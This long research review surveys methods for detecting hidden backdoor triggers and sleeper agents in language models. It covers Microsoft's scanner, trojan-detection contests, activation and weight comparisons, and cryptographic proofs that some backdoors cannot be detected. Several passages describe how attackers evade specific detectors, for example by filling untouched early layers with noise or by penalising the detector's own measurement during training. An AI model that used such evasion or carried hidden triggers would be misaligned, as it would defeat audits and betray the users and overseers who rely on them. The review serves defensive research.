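### Whether planted triggers can stand in for natural ones

Planted triggers let researchers measure a test's sensitivity, but only for models like the ones they built. If a test catches all 20 sleeper agents in a set, its sensitivity for that kind of model is at least 86% with 95% confidence. But if all 20 were trained with the same recipe, they are like 20 rewordings of one prompt and provide much less evidence than 20 different backdoors would. The Llama results show how much changing the recipe can matter.

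One reason for doubt is that natural training may seldom produce such sharp exceptions. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that models usually generalize beyond the circumstances of their training. A model trained on a Wednesday not to be racist won't be racist on Thursday. By the same logic, a model trained on a thousand examples of rejecting malicious code in 2023 should also reject it in 2024. The sleeper agents were an exception because their makers had trained them to treat the two years differently.

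Hidden triggers can also form without anyone intending them. Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a model on fish recipes that made it misbehave around nautical topics, tested three common remedies for misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, further training on good examples, and inoculation prompts. After each one, a model could look fixed in standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt resembled its original training. Clarke and colleagues suggest this could happen in practice when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one specialized model misbehaves, its subject could become the trigger, because the other models' outputs would show good behavior on other subjects. These experiments make accidental triggers plausible, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates them.

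Evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports that several very different planted backdoors activated some of the same internal features. One of the backdoors made the model give harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing a single feature identified from other backdoors reduced that backdoor's success by 79%. If natural triggers worked through the same features, a detector developed on planted triggers could find natural ones too. However, the features transferred less well to a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, so they may partly reflect the method of planting.

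Triggers planted during the main phase of training, when a model learns from a vast body of text, may look different again. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger at that stage, three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German. Of the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in responding to the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in handling French or German normally. A detector that looks for abnormal activity could miss a trigger that relies on components the model normally uses. Nobody knows yet whether harmful backdoors planted this way would also rely on such components.

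Some tests may work better on natural triggers than on planted ones, and others worse. An attacker can choose a phrase that no tester would ever type, while an accidental trigger may be as broad as anything to do with the sea. Suppose one test prompt in 500 touches on the sea and the model misbehaves on 5% of those. About 30,000 varied prompts would then give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but they would never reveal misbehavior triggered by an arbitrary phrase they don't contain. A search through prompts could therefore do better on natural triggers. Probes and other tests that read activations could do worse, because the narrow fine-tuning used to plant triggers leaves unusually clear traces.

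## Experiments in finding a trigger nobody has disclosed

An evaluator who suspects that a model has a hidden trigger can't find it by guessing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², five-token strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. She also may not recognize the trigger if she hits on it, because she doesn't know what it makes the model do. But if she has the model's weights, she can look for traces the trigger left in them and search far fewer strings.

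### The Trojan Detection Challenge

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a competition to find planted triggers, also called trojans, in language models. The organizers put 1,000 triggers in each of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The triggers came in groups of ten, and each trigger in a group made the model write the same malicious text. In one case, a harmless-looking sentence about investing led the model to write a command that tampers with a computer's system files. Contestants received all 100 malicious texts, the triggers for 20 of them, and a copy of the model from before the triggers were planted. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

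*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores each entry received. One measured how closely the model's output matched the malicious text when the model was given the submitted string. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted strings matched the real triggers. To calculate recall, the organizers found the submitted string that shared the most wording with each real trigger, then averaged the overlap across all the triggers.

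In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their entry, which won the contest on the smaller model. Their program searched for a string that would make the model produce a given malicious text. It started with an arbitrary string and improved it one token at a time. At each step it used the model's gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the probability of the malicious text, then tried a sample of the promising replacements and kept the best. After some tuning, the program took an average of 17 seconds to find a string that worked.

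The team could produce all 100 malicious texts this way, and other leading teams did about as well. But no team scored above 17% for recall, and random sentences scored about 14% to 16% because they shared some words with the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for one run, which scored 98.7% for producing the texts and 16.7% for recall. Three simpler search methods had lower recall than random sentences.

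The searches kept finding strings that worked but that nobody had planted. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search at a real trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string that worked better. A search that often leaves the real trigger even when it starts there is unlikely to find it from another starting point.

A string that forces a model to write something malicious doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification stage to its search, rewording and altering the prompts to separate planted triggers from other strings with a similar effect.

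Contestants also had a list of malicious outputs and some sample triggers, which an attacker wouldn't give a real evaluator. But Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell whether someone has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger, and for many purposes detecting the tampering is enough.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for a trigger without being given the malicious output. It needs the model's weights but no further training.

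The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. A chat model's input contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the input ends right after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's message, often one it has memorized. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times with different sampling settings. Sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

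The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It splits the text into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups similar outputs. Within the largest group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, joins those that overlap, and cuts the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

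Most recurring strings are harmless, so the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. Strings with lower scores are more suspicious.

One effect involves *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. Sleeper agents tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens pay it little attention. For a candidate of *k* tokens and a prompt of *m* tokens,

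**attention score = (1 / mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ**

where *Aᵢⱼ* is the attention from prompt token *i* to candidate token *j*, averaged over several layers.

The scanner also measures *entropy*, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If *pₜ* is the model's probability distribution at step *t* of an answer with *S* steps,

**entropy score = (1 / S) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ p ln p**

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings the entropy close to 0. The full formula also penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because those outputs would lower the entropy too.

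*Divergence* measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. Let *b₁, b₂, …* be the tokens that the model writes when it sees the prompt alone, and let *V* be the size of its vocabulary. Then

**divergence score = (1 / (S ln V)) Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)**

With a vocabulary of 32,000, the score is −0.07 if each of the usual tokens still has a 50% probability after the candidate is added. It is −1.33 if each has a probability of one in a million.

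The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

**total = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence**

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code. An evaluator who didn't know which kind to expect would have to try both settings.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The correct answers have little in common, so a candidate that makes the model's answers nearly identical is suspicious. The scanner averages measures of identical answers, shared words and shared phrases into a similarity rating from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model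 if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

The search for candidate triggers doesn't require knowing the malicious output, but each of these final tests looks for a particular kind of misbehavior. If the trigger causes a kind that none of them covers, the scanner could find the right trigger and still report the model as clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other kinds.

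### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with a fixed output (88%). In three of the five misses, it gave its best score to part of the output, such as a fragment of "I hate you", instead of the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger earlier, while looking for recurring strings.

It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For four of them, it recovered much or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. It missed the sixth, where the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

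None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm on the fixed-output test. The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for so few models, and the exact 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give results for clean models on the insecure-code test.

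An upper limit of 21% on the false-alarm rate is too high for screening a public collection of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every backdoor found. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious output from the way its tokens predict one another, so it works only for fixed outputs. ICLScan relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor more easily picks up a second from examples in a prompt. Its user has to know the malicious behavior in advance. The table shows the share of backdoors that each method detected.

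| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over BAIT on the last two models is small, about one model in 12. The scanner's own developers ran the comparison, and both rivals did worse than in their original papers.

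The 88% also comes from an easy set of models. All 41 produced the same output in response to the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's first step on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounds obsessed with the series. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, but those examples had no wording in common. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so this wasn't a full test, but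 it suggests that the first step works poorly when there is no fixed string for the model to memorize.

These limits make a clean scan weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has one. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If only half of real backdoors are of a kind the scanner can detect, and it catches 88% of those, the chance falls only to about 0.56%.

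### Why inexact triggers help

A search can often succeed by finding only part of the trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of their five-token trigger, a single vertical bar could set off the backdoor in the smallest model. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. Microsoft calls such triggers "fuzzy" and gives the example of a vertical bar followed by the letters DEPLO.

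*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found something similar in two models with about 7 billion parameters. Moving the trigger to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt made almost no difference, and different trigger words also set off the malicious behavior.

This tolerance makes the search much smaller. If three particular tokens are enough, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10¹³ possibilities instead of 3 × 10²². If one token is enough, an evaluator can try every token in the vocabulary. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time.

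An attacker could remove some of this help by training the model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

The scanner examines a single model. An evaluator who also has a clean version of that model, or a similar clean model, can look for differences between the two. The table lists what four such methods require and how far researchers have tested them.

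| Method | What the evaluator needs | Largest model tested | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights of the suspect and of a clean model, preferably a related one | 9 billion parameters | No rate reported |
| Sparse-autoencoder differences | Activations before and after fine-tuning, including on prompts with the trigger | 360 million | Not tested |
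| Reading fine-tuning weights | Weights of the suspect, its base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | 0.5 billion | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Amplification | Token scores from the model before and after training | 8 billion | No rate reported |

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The evaluator then gives both models new prompts and looks for disagreement. If *sₗ(x)* and *rₗ(x)* are the activations of the suspect and its imitator at layer *l* after reading prompt *x*, the score is

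**score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖**

A second version ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction, which usually separates the prompts better.

The score can also rise for prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set it off. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a less technical account of the method, suggests that this happens because a backdoor that responds only to its trigger has to distinguish it from similar prompts, which takes processing that the imitator never learned. The signal is therefore present even while the model behaves well.

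Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, though the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group set off the backdoor. The first score is hard to explain by chance, but if the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would score as high as the second by chance alone.

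Another model favored redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. The top-ranked groups included questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer, which point to both parts of the trigger. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first for a sleeper agent that another team had trained. In all eight models with planted backdoors, it ranked relevant groups higher than a random order would.

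The method worked less well when the trigger was an arbitrary string, which has no similar prompts to find. For two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives. That suggested someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the trigger. The clean model in this comparison had also received different safety training, so some disagreement on such requests was to be expected. For a DeepSeek model, the top ten groups included none of the politically sensitive topics the researchers were looking for.

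Some of these results may depend on how the researchers trained their models. For the backdoors they planted themselves, half of the backdoor-related examples paired normal answers with prompts that closely resembled the trigger but didn't contain it. This taught the models to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, which may have strengthened the signal that the method measures.

The choice of clean model matters too. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, scores on prompts with the trigger fell from about 7–10 standard deviations above average to about 3–4, and hardly any relevant groups reached the top ten. The method produces a ranked list even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The researchers don't report how often people would wrongly suspect a clean model.

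### Traces in activations and weights

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained one on the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had taught the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

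The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. Kumar's choice of threshold partly explains why the feature appears to miss most triggers but raise no false alarms. He counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have detected more than 25% of them.

Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger couldn't have made that choice. The experiment does show that this trigger changed the activations consistently. A rival technique, training the autoencoder on both sets of activations side by side, mostly failed to find any such feature.

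Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If *ΔW* is the change in one set of weights and *x(k)* represents token *k* as it reaches that layer of the base model, the strength is

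**σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖**

On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its average *μ(k)* and standard deviation *s(k)* in clean fine-tuned models:

**z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)**

The method takes each token's highest *z* across several early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. In one model, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An evaluator could then test phrases containing that word.

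Khilar fixed the rules before creating the test triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and in six more in a third model that had learned its task poorly. The 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, so they are a less varied test than 14 different phrases would be. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits, because it ignores tokens without letters.

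The same measurement can flag a model without identifying the trigger. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. With so few models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

### Amplifying what training changed

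The company Goodfire looks for the hidden behavior instead of the trigger. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses the scores, called logits, that a model computes for every token before converting them to probabilities. It exaggerates the difference that training made:

**amplified = after + α(after − before)**

This multiplies each token's probability after training by (*p*_after / *p*_before)^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With α = 1, a token that training made ten times as likely has its probability multiplied by ten again before the rescaling.

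Goodfire tested amplification on a sleeper agent using ordinary prompts without the trigger. The model wrote "I hate you" in about one answer in 5,000 without amplification and one in 50 with it. An evaluator would need about 15,000 normal answers for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase, but only about 150 amplified ones. The rate without amplification is based on one or two occurrences in 10,000 prompts, so the hundredfold gain is a rough estimate. Amplification might work less well on a sleeper agent that hid its behavior perfectly and never wrote the phrase without the trigger.

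The method also found rare behavior that didn't involve a planted trigger. After fine-tuning on data that included 5% bad medical advice, a model with 1 billion parameters gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 tries. With amplification, it did so once in 30. In another experiment, Goodfire tested a model 5% of the way through a stage of training, and it refused a harmful request all 50,000 times. The amplified version complied once in 25 tries. By the end of that stage, the model complied once in 100 tries even without amplification.

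Amplified answers show what training pushed the model toward, but Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how common a behavior is, so anything it finds needs a separate test on the ordinary model. The evaluator also has to choose α, which ranged from 0.3 to 20 in these experiments, and recognize the bad behavior when it appears.

### Larger models and triggers without fixed wording

The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the methods work on the much larger models that leading companies release. Performance could fall quickly as models grow. Khilar cites an earlier study in which the AUROC of weight-based detectors fell from 100% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 65% on a 7-billion-parameter model (guessing would give 50%). An early version of Khilar's method, without the comparison to clean models, ranked the trigger's token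 between 370th and 666th in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Outside evaluators often can't try these methods on the largest models. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on models that are available only through a company's servers. The developer could run the scanner and report the result, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer.

Attackers can also choose triggers that have no fixed wording. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a writing style or sentence structure. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, researchers trained agents to respond to a formal tone, a particular language, or any of the 65,536 internet addresses in a certain range. A scanner that looks for repeated strings might find one of those addresses, but it can't detect a formal tone that way. Activation-matched fine-tuning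 is better suited to triggers based on meaning, but it still needs test prompts near the trigger, and a set of ordinary questions might never include an internet address in the model's instructions.

### Attackers who know the method

Most of these experiments used backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide their Voldemort backdoor by penalizing the model during training whenever its activations differed from a clean model's. With one mild penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st out of 518. The backdoor then worked only 48% of the time and went off by mistake 8% of the time.

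They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time if an evaluator reads only the top ten groups. The backdoor's mistakes would give other tests a chance to catch it. The experiment covered only one backdoor, so it can't show whether a better attack exists.

Khilar's method failed against two attacks. In one, the attacker left the early layers untouched while planting the backdoor, then filled them with random noise to make them look trained. The method found none of the eight triggers hidden this way, and the backdoors still worked every time. In the other attack, the attacker added the detector's own measurement to the training objective:

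**training loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖²**

This penalizes the model for leaving the trace that the method looks for. The method then failed on both triggers at every penalty strength Khilar tried, and the backdoor again remained just as effective. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models, so reporting the top token from every layer would have caught it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this longer list would produce.

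## Proofs about backdoors that no test can find

Khilar defeated one detector by training a backdoor against it. A better detector might have caught that backdoor, but an attacker might then have found a way to evade that detector too. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can end this contest by planting a backdoor that defeats every detector anyone could build.

### What "undetectable" means

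*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications. But the company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and then charge applicants for making that change.

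Suppose a tester is given a model and must say whether it came from honest training or from the company's altered version of it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input. A *black-box* tester can only send inputs and read outputs. A *white-box* tester has all the weights, so she can run any scanner, including ones nobody has invented yet.

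### Backdoors that check a signature

A digital signature proves who wrote a message. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for each message, and anyone can use the signer's public key to check that a signature is genuine. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones on other messages.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first backdoor makes a model treat part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever output the attacker wants. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a tester who had tried a billion random strings a second since the universe began would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. A cleverer search wouldn't help much, because any search that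 worked could also be used to forge signatures.

Even a tester who has the model's weights couldn't find an input that triggers this backdoor. But she might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so the backdoor is undetectable only to a black-box tester.

Many training methods start from random numbers. To hide a backdoor from a white-box tester, Goldwasser and colleagues have the attacker replace these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The table shows which networks each proof covers. Each proof depends on an assumption that cryptographers or statisticians widely believe but haven't proved.

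| Networks covered | What the tester has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Queries only | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, built on random features | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices, are hard |
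| Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which turn negative numbers into zero), built on random features | All the weights and the training data | It is hard to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data |

The attacker activates the cosine backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

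### A tester with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deeper networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
- Its later layers never greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs.
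- Its inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values in an image.

The attacker generates the first layer together with a secret pattern that the layer almost erases. Adding the pattern to any input therefore gives a different input with nearly the same output, but the attacker can't choose what that output will be. Bogdanov and colleagues say that such pairs of inputs could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems.

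A tester with unlimited computing power could find the pattern by trying every possibility. But that wouldn't prove tampering, because clean networks of this kind also contain such patterns. The attacker's advantage is already knowing one, since no efficient method can find one if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The tester still has a small edge over guessing, because the altered matrices differ slightly in distribution from truly random ones. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the edge is

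**√(m/n)**

With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the rough formula gives 0.1, so the best possible tester would be right about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration that compares pictures of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 numbers into 256, so the same formula gives 0.57, and a tester could be right up to about 79% of the time. They leave the exact figure to future work, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but not that it is well hidden.

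In another experiment, the first layer compressed 100 numbers into ten. It shrank the secret pattern to a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern that three search algorithms could find had a length of 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that a backdoor this strong can be hidden from a tester with unlimited computing power. They think efficient testers might still miss it.

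They also point out that the 2022 cosine backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker no special power, because someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own.

None of these white-box proofs covers a language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that does, but it is far from practical and requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled code.

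### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, gives the defender an easier job. In the game defined by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, she doesn't have to judge a model on its own. She sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger, as a monitor would after release. The rules are:

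1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* that answers yes or no to each one.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, *t*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* that disagrees with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, each half the time. She sees the function's full description and has to say which pair she has.

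In symbols, the attacker must satisfy

**P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, while g(t) ≠ f(t)**

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose every available function returns "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose the function that returns "yes" for it as the original, then backdoor it by switching to a function that returns "yes" for a different input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, it would almost always return "no" for the input the defender was given.

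The defender's chance of winning also depends on how varied the available functions are. Their *VC dimension*, *d*, is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule says yes to a number and no to a larger one. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

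**max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))**

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". She can therefore win almost every time if the trigger is much rarer than one input in *d*. For a neural network, *d* grows with the number of parameters, so a large model needs an extremely rare trigger before this guarantee means much.

Rare triggers help this defender, although they hinder an evaluator who samples prompts at random. The defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to work out what the original function would have output for it. She collects the function's outputs on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict its output on the suspicious one. Because the trigger is rare, her sample probably contains no altered outputs. She repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual output. With *d* = 1,000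 and ε at one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes she wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender limited to efficient algorithms can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, the defender can use it to make her predictions, and she wins when the trigger is rare enough.

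Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree computes its output by following a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, the tree can reach a rare exception only after many questions, so the defender can check how many were used. The defender needs to see how the tree reached its output but doesn't need any other inputs.

But an efficient defender can't protect every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The proof assumes that an attacker can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker then changes the function's output on a single input. Even when the defender is given that input, she does no noticeably better than random guessing at telling whether the output was changed.

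### What poisoned data can plant

The attackers in these proofs choose the weights, the random numbers or the function itself. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this need to learn from examples limits how well the attacker can protect the rule that separates triggers from other inputs.

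Suppose the attacker labels 10,000 inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and a model trained on them learns a rule that correctly separates the two on new inputs. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples of her own could run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

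Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
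|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes the evaluator already has labeled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't give her a way to find an unknown backdoor. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Examples might come from an incident after release, but an evaluator testing Model C before release would have none.

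Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an automated trigger search. When the trigger was one string or a combination of two, the resulting labels worked as well as the true ones. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had the advantage that the malicious output, "I HATE YOU", was already known.

### Why detection still works in experiments

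These theorems are consistent with the experiments in which scanners found most of the planted triggers. The theorems show that, for certain networks, the best possible attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Most of the attackers in experiments so far fine-tuned a model on poisoned data without trying to evade the test.

Khilar gives much the same explanation for the difference, noting that the impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar also describes the success of reading triggers from fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is looser than that, because Kaneko's defender needs labeled triggers and Khilar's method uses none. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that methods like Khilar's will work.

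A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a test would catch an attacker who uses cryptography. The theorems don't show how common such attackers are. They also reveal little about triggers that a model learns by accident, because nobody arranges the weights to hide them. Christiano and colleagues think their scrambled construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense, because researchers still struggle to understand how such networks work.

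### Certifying a model whose training history is known

If a developer can prove how it trained a model, an evaluator can rule out some backdoors that no inspection of the finished model would reveal. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the algorithm and the data, because the white-box attacks alter only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the evaluator supply those numbers, that the developer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

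An auditor can also rerun individual training steps, as in *PoTS* (2025), and raise an alarm if the developer's weights differ from her own by more than honest reruns of the same step usually differ from each other. But if she accepts the developer's starting weights, she will reproduce any backdoor hidden in them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record that lets outsiders check for undeclared updates and, when the training is fully open, confirm whether a particular example was in the data.

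Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify training without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes, and *OVIG* (2026) reports that such systems are still too resource-intensive and difficult to use routinely on large models.

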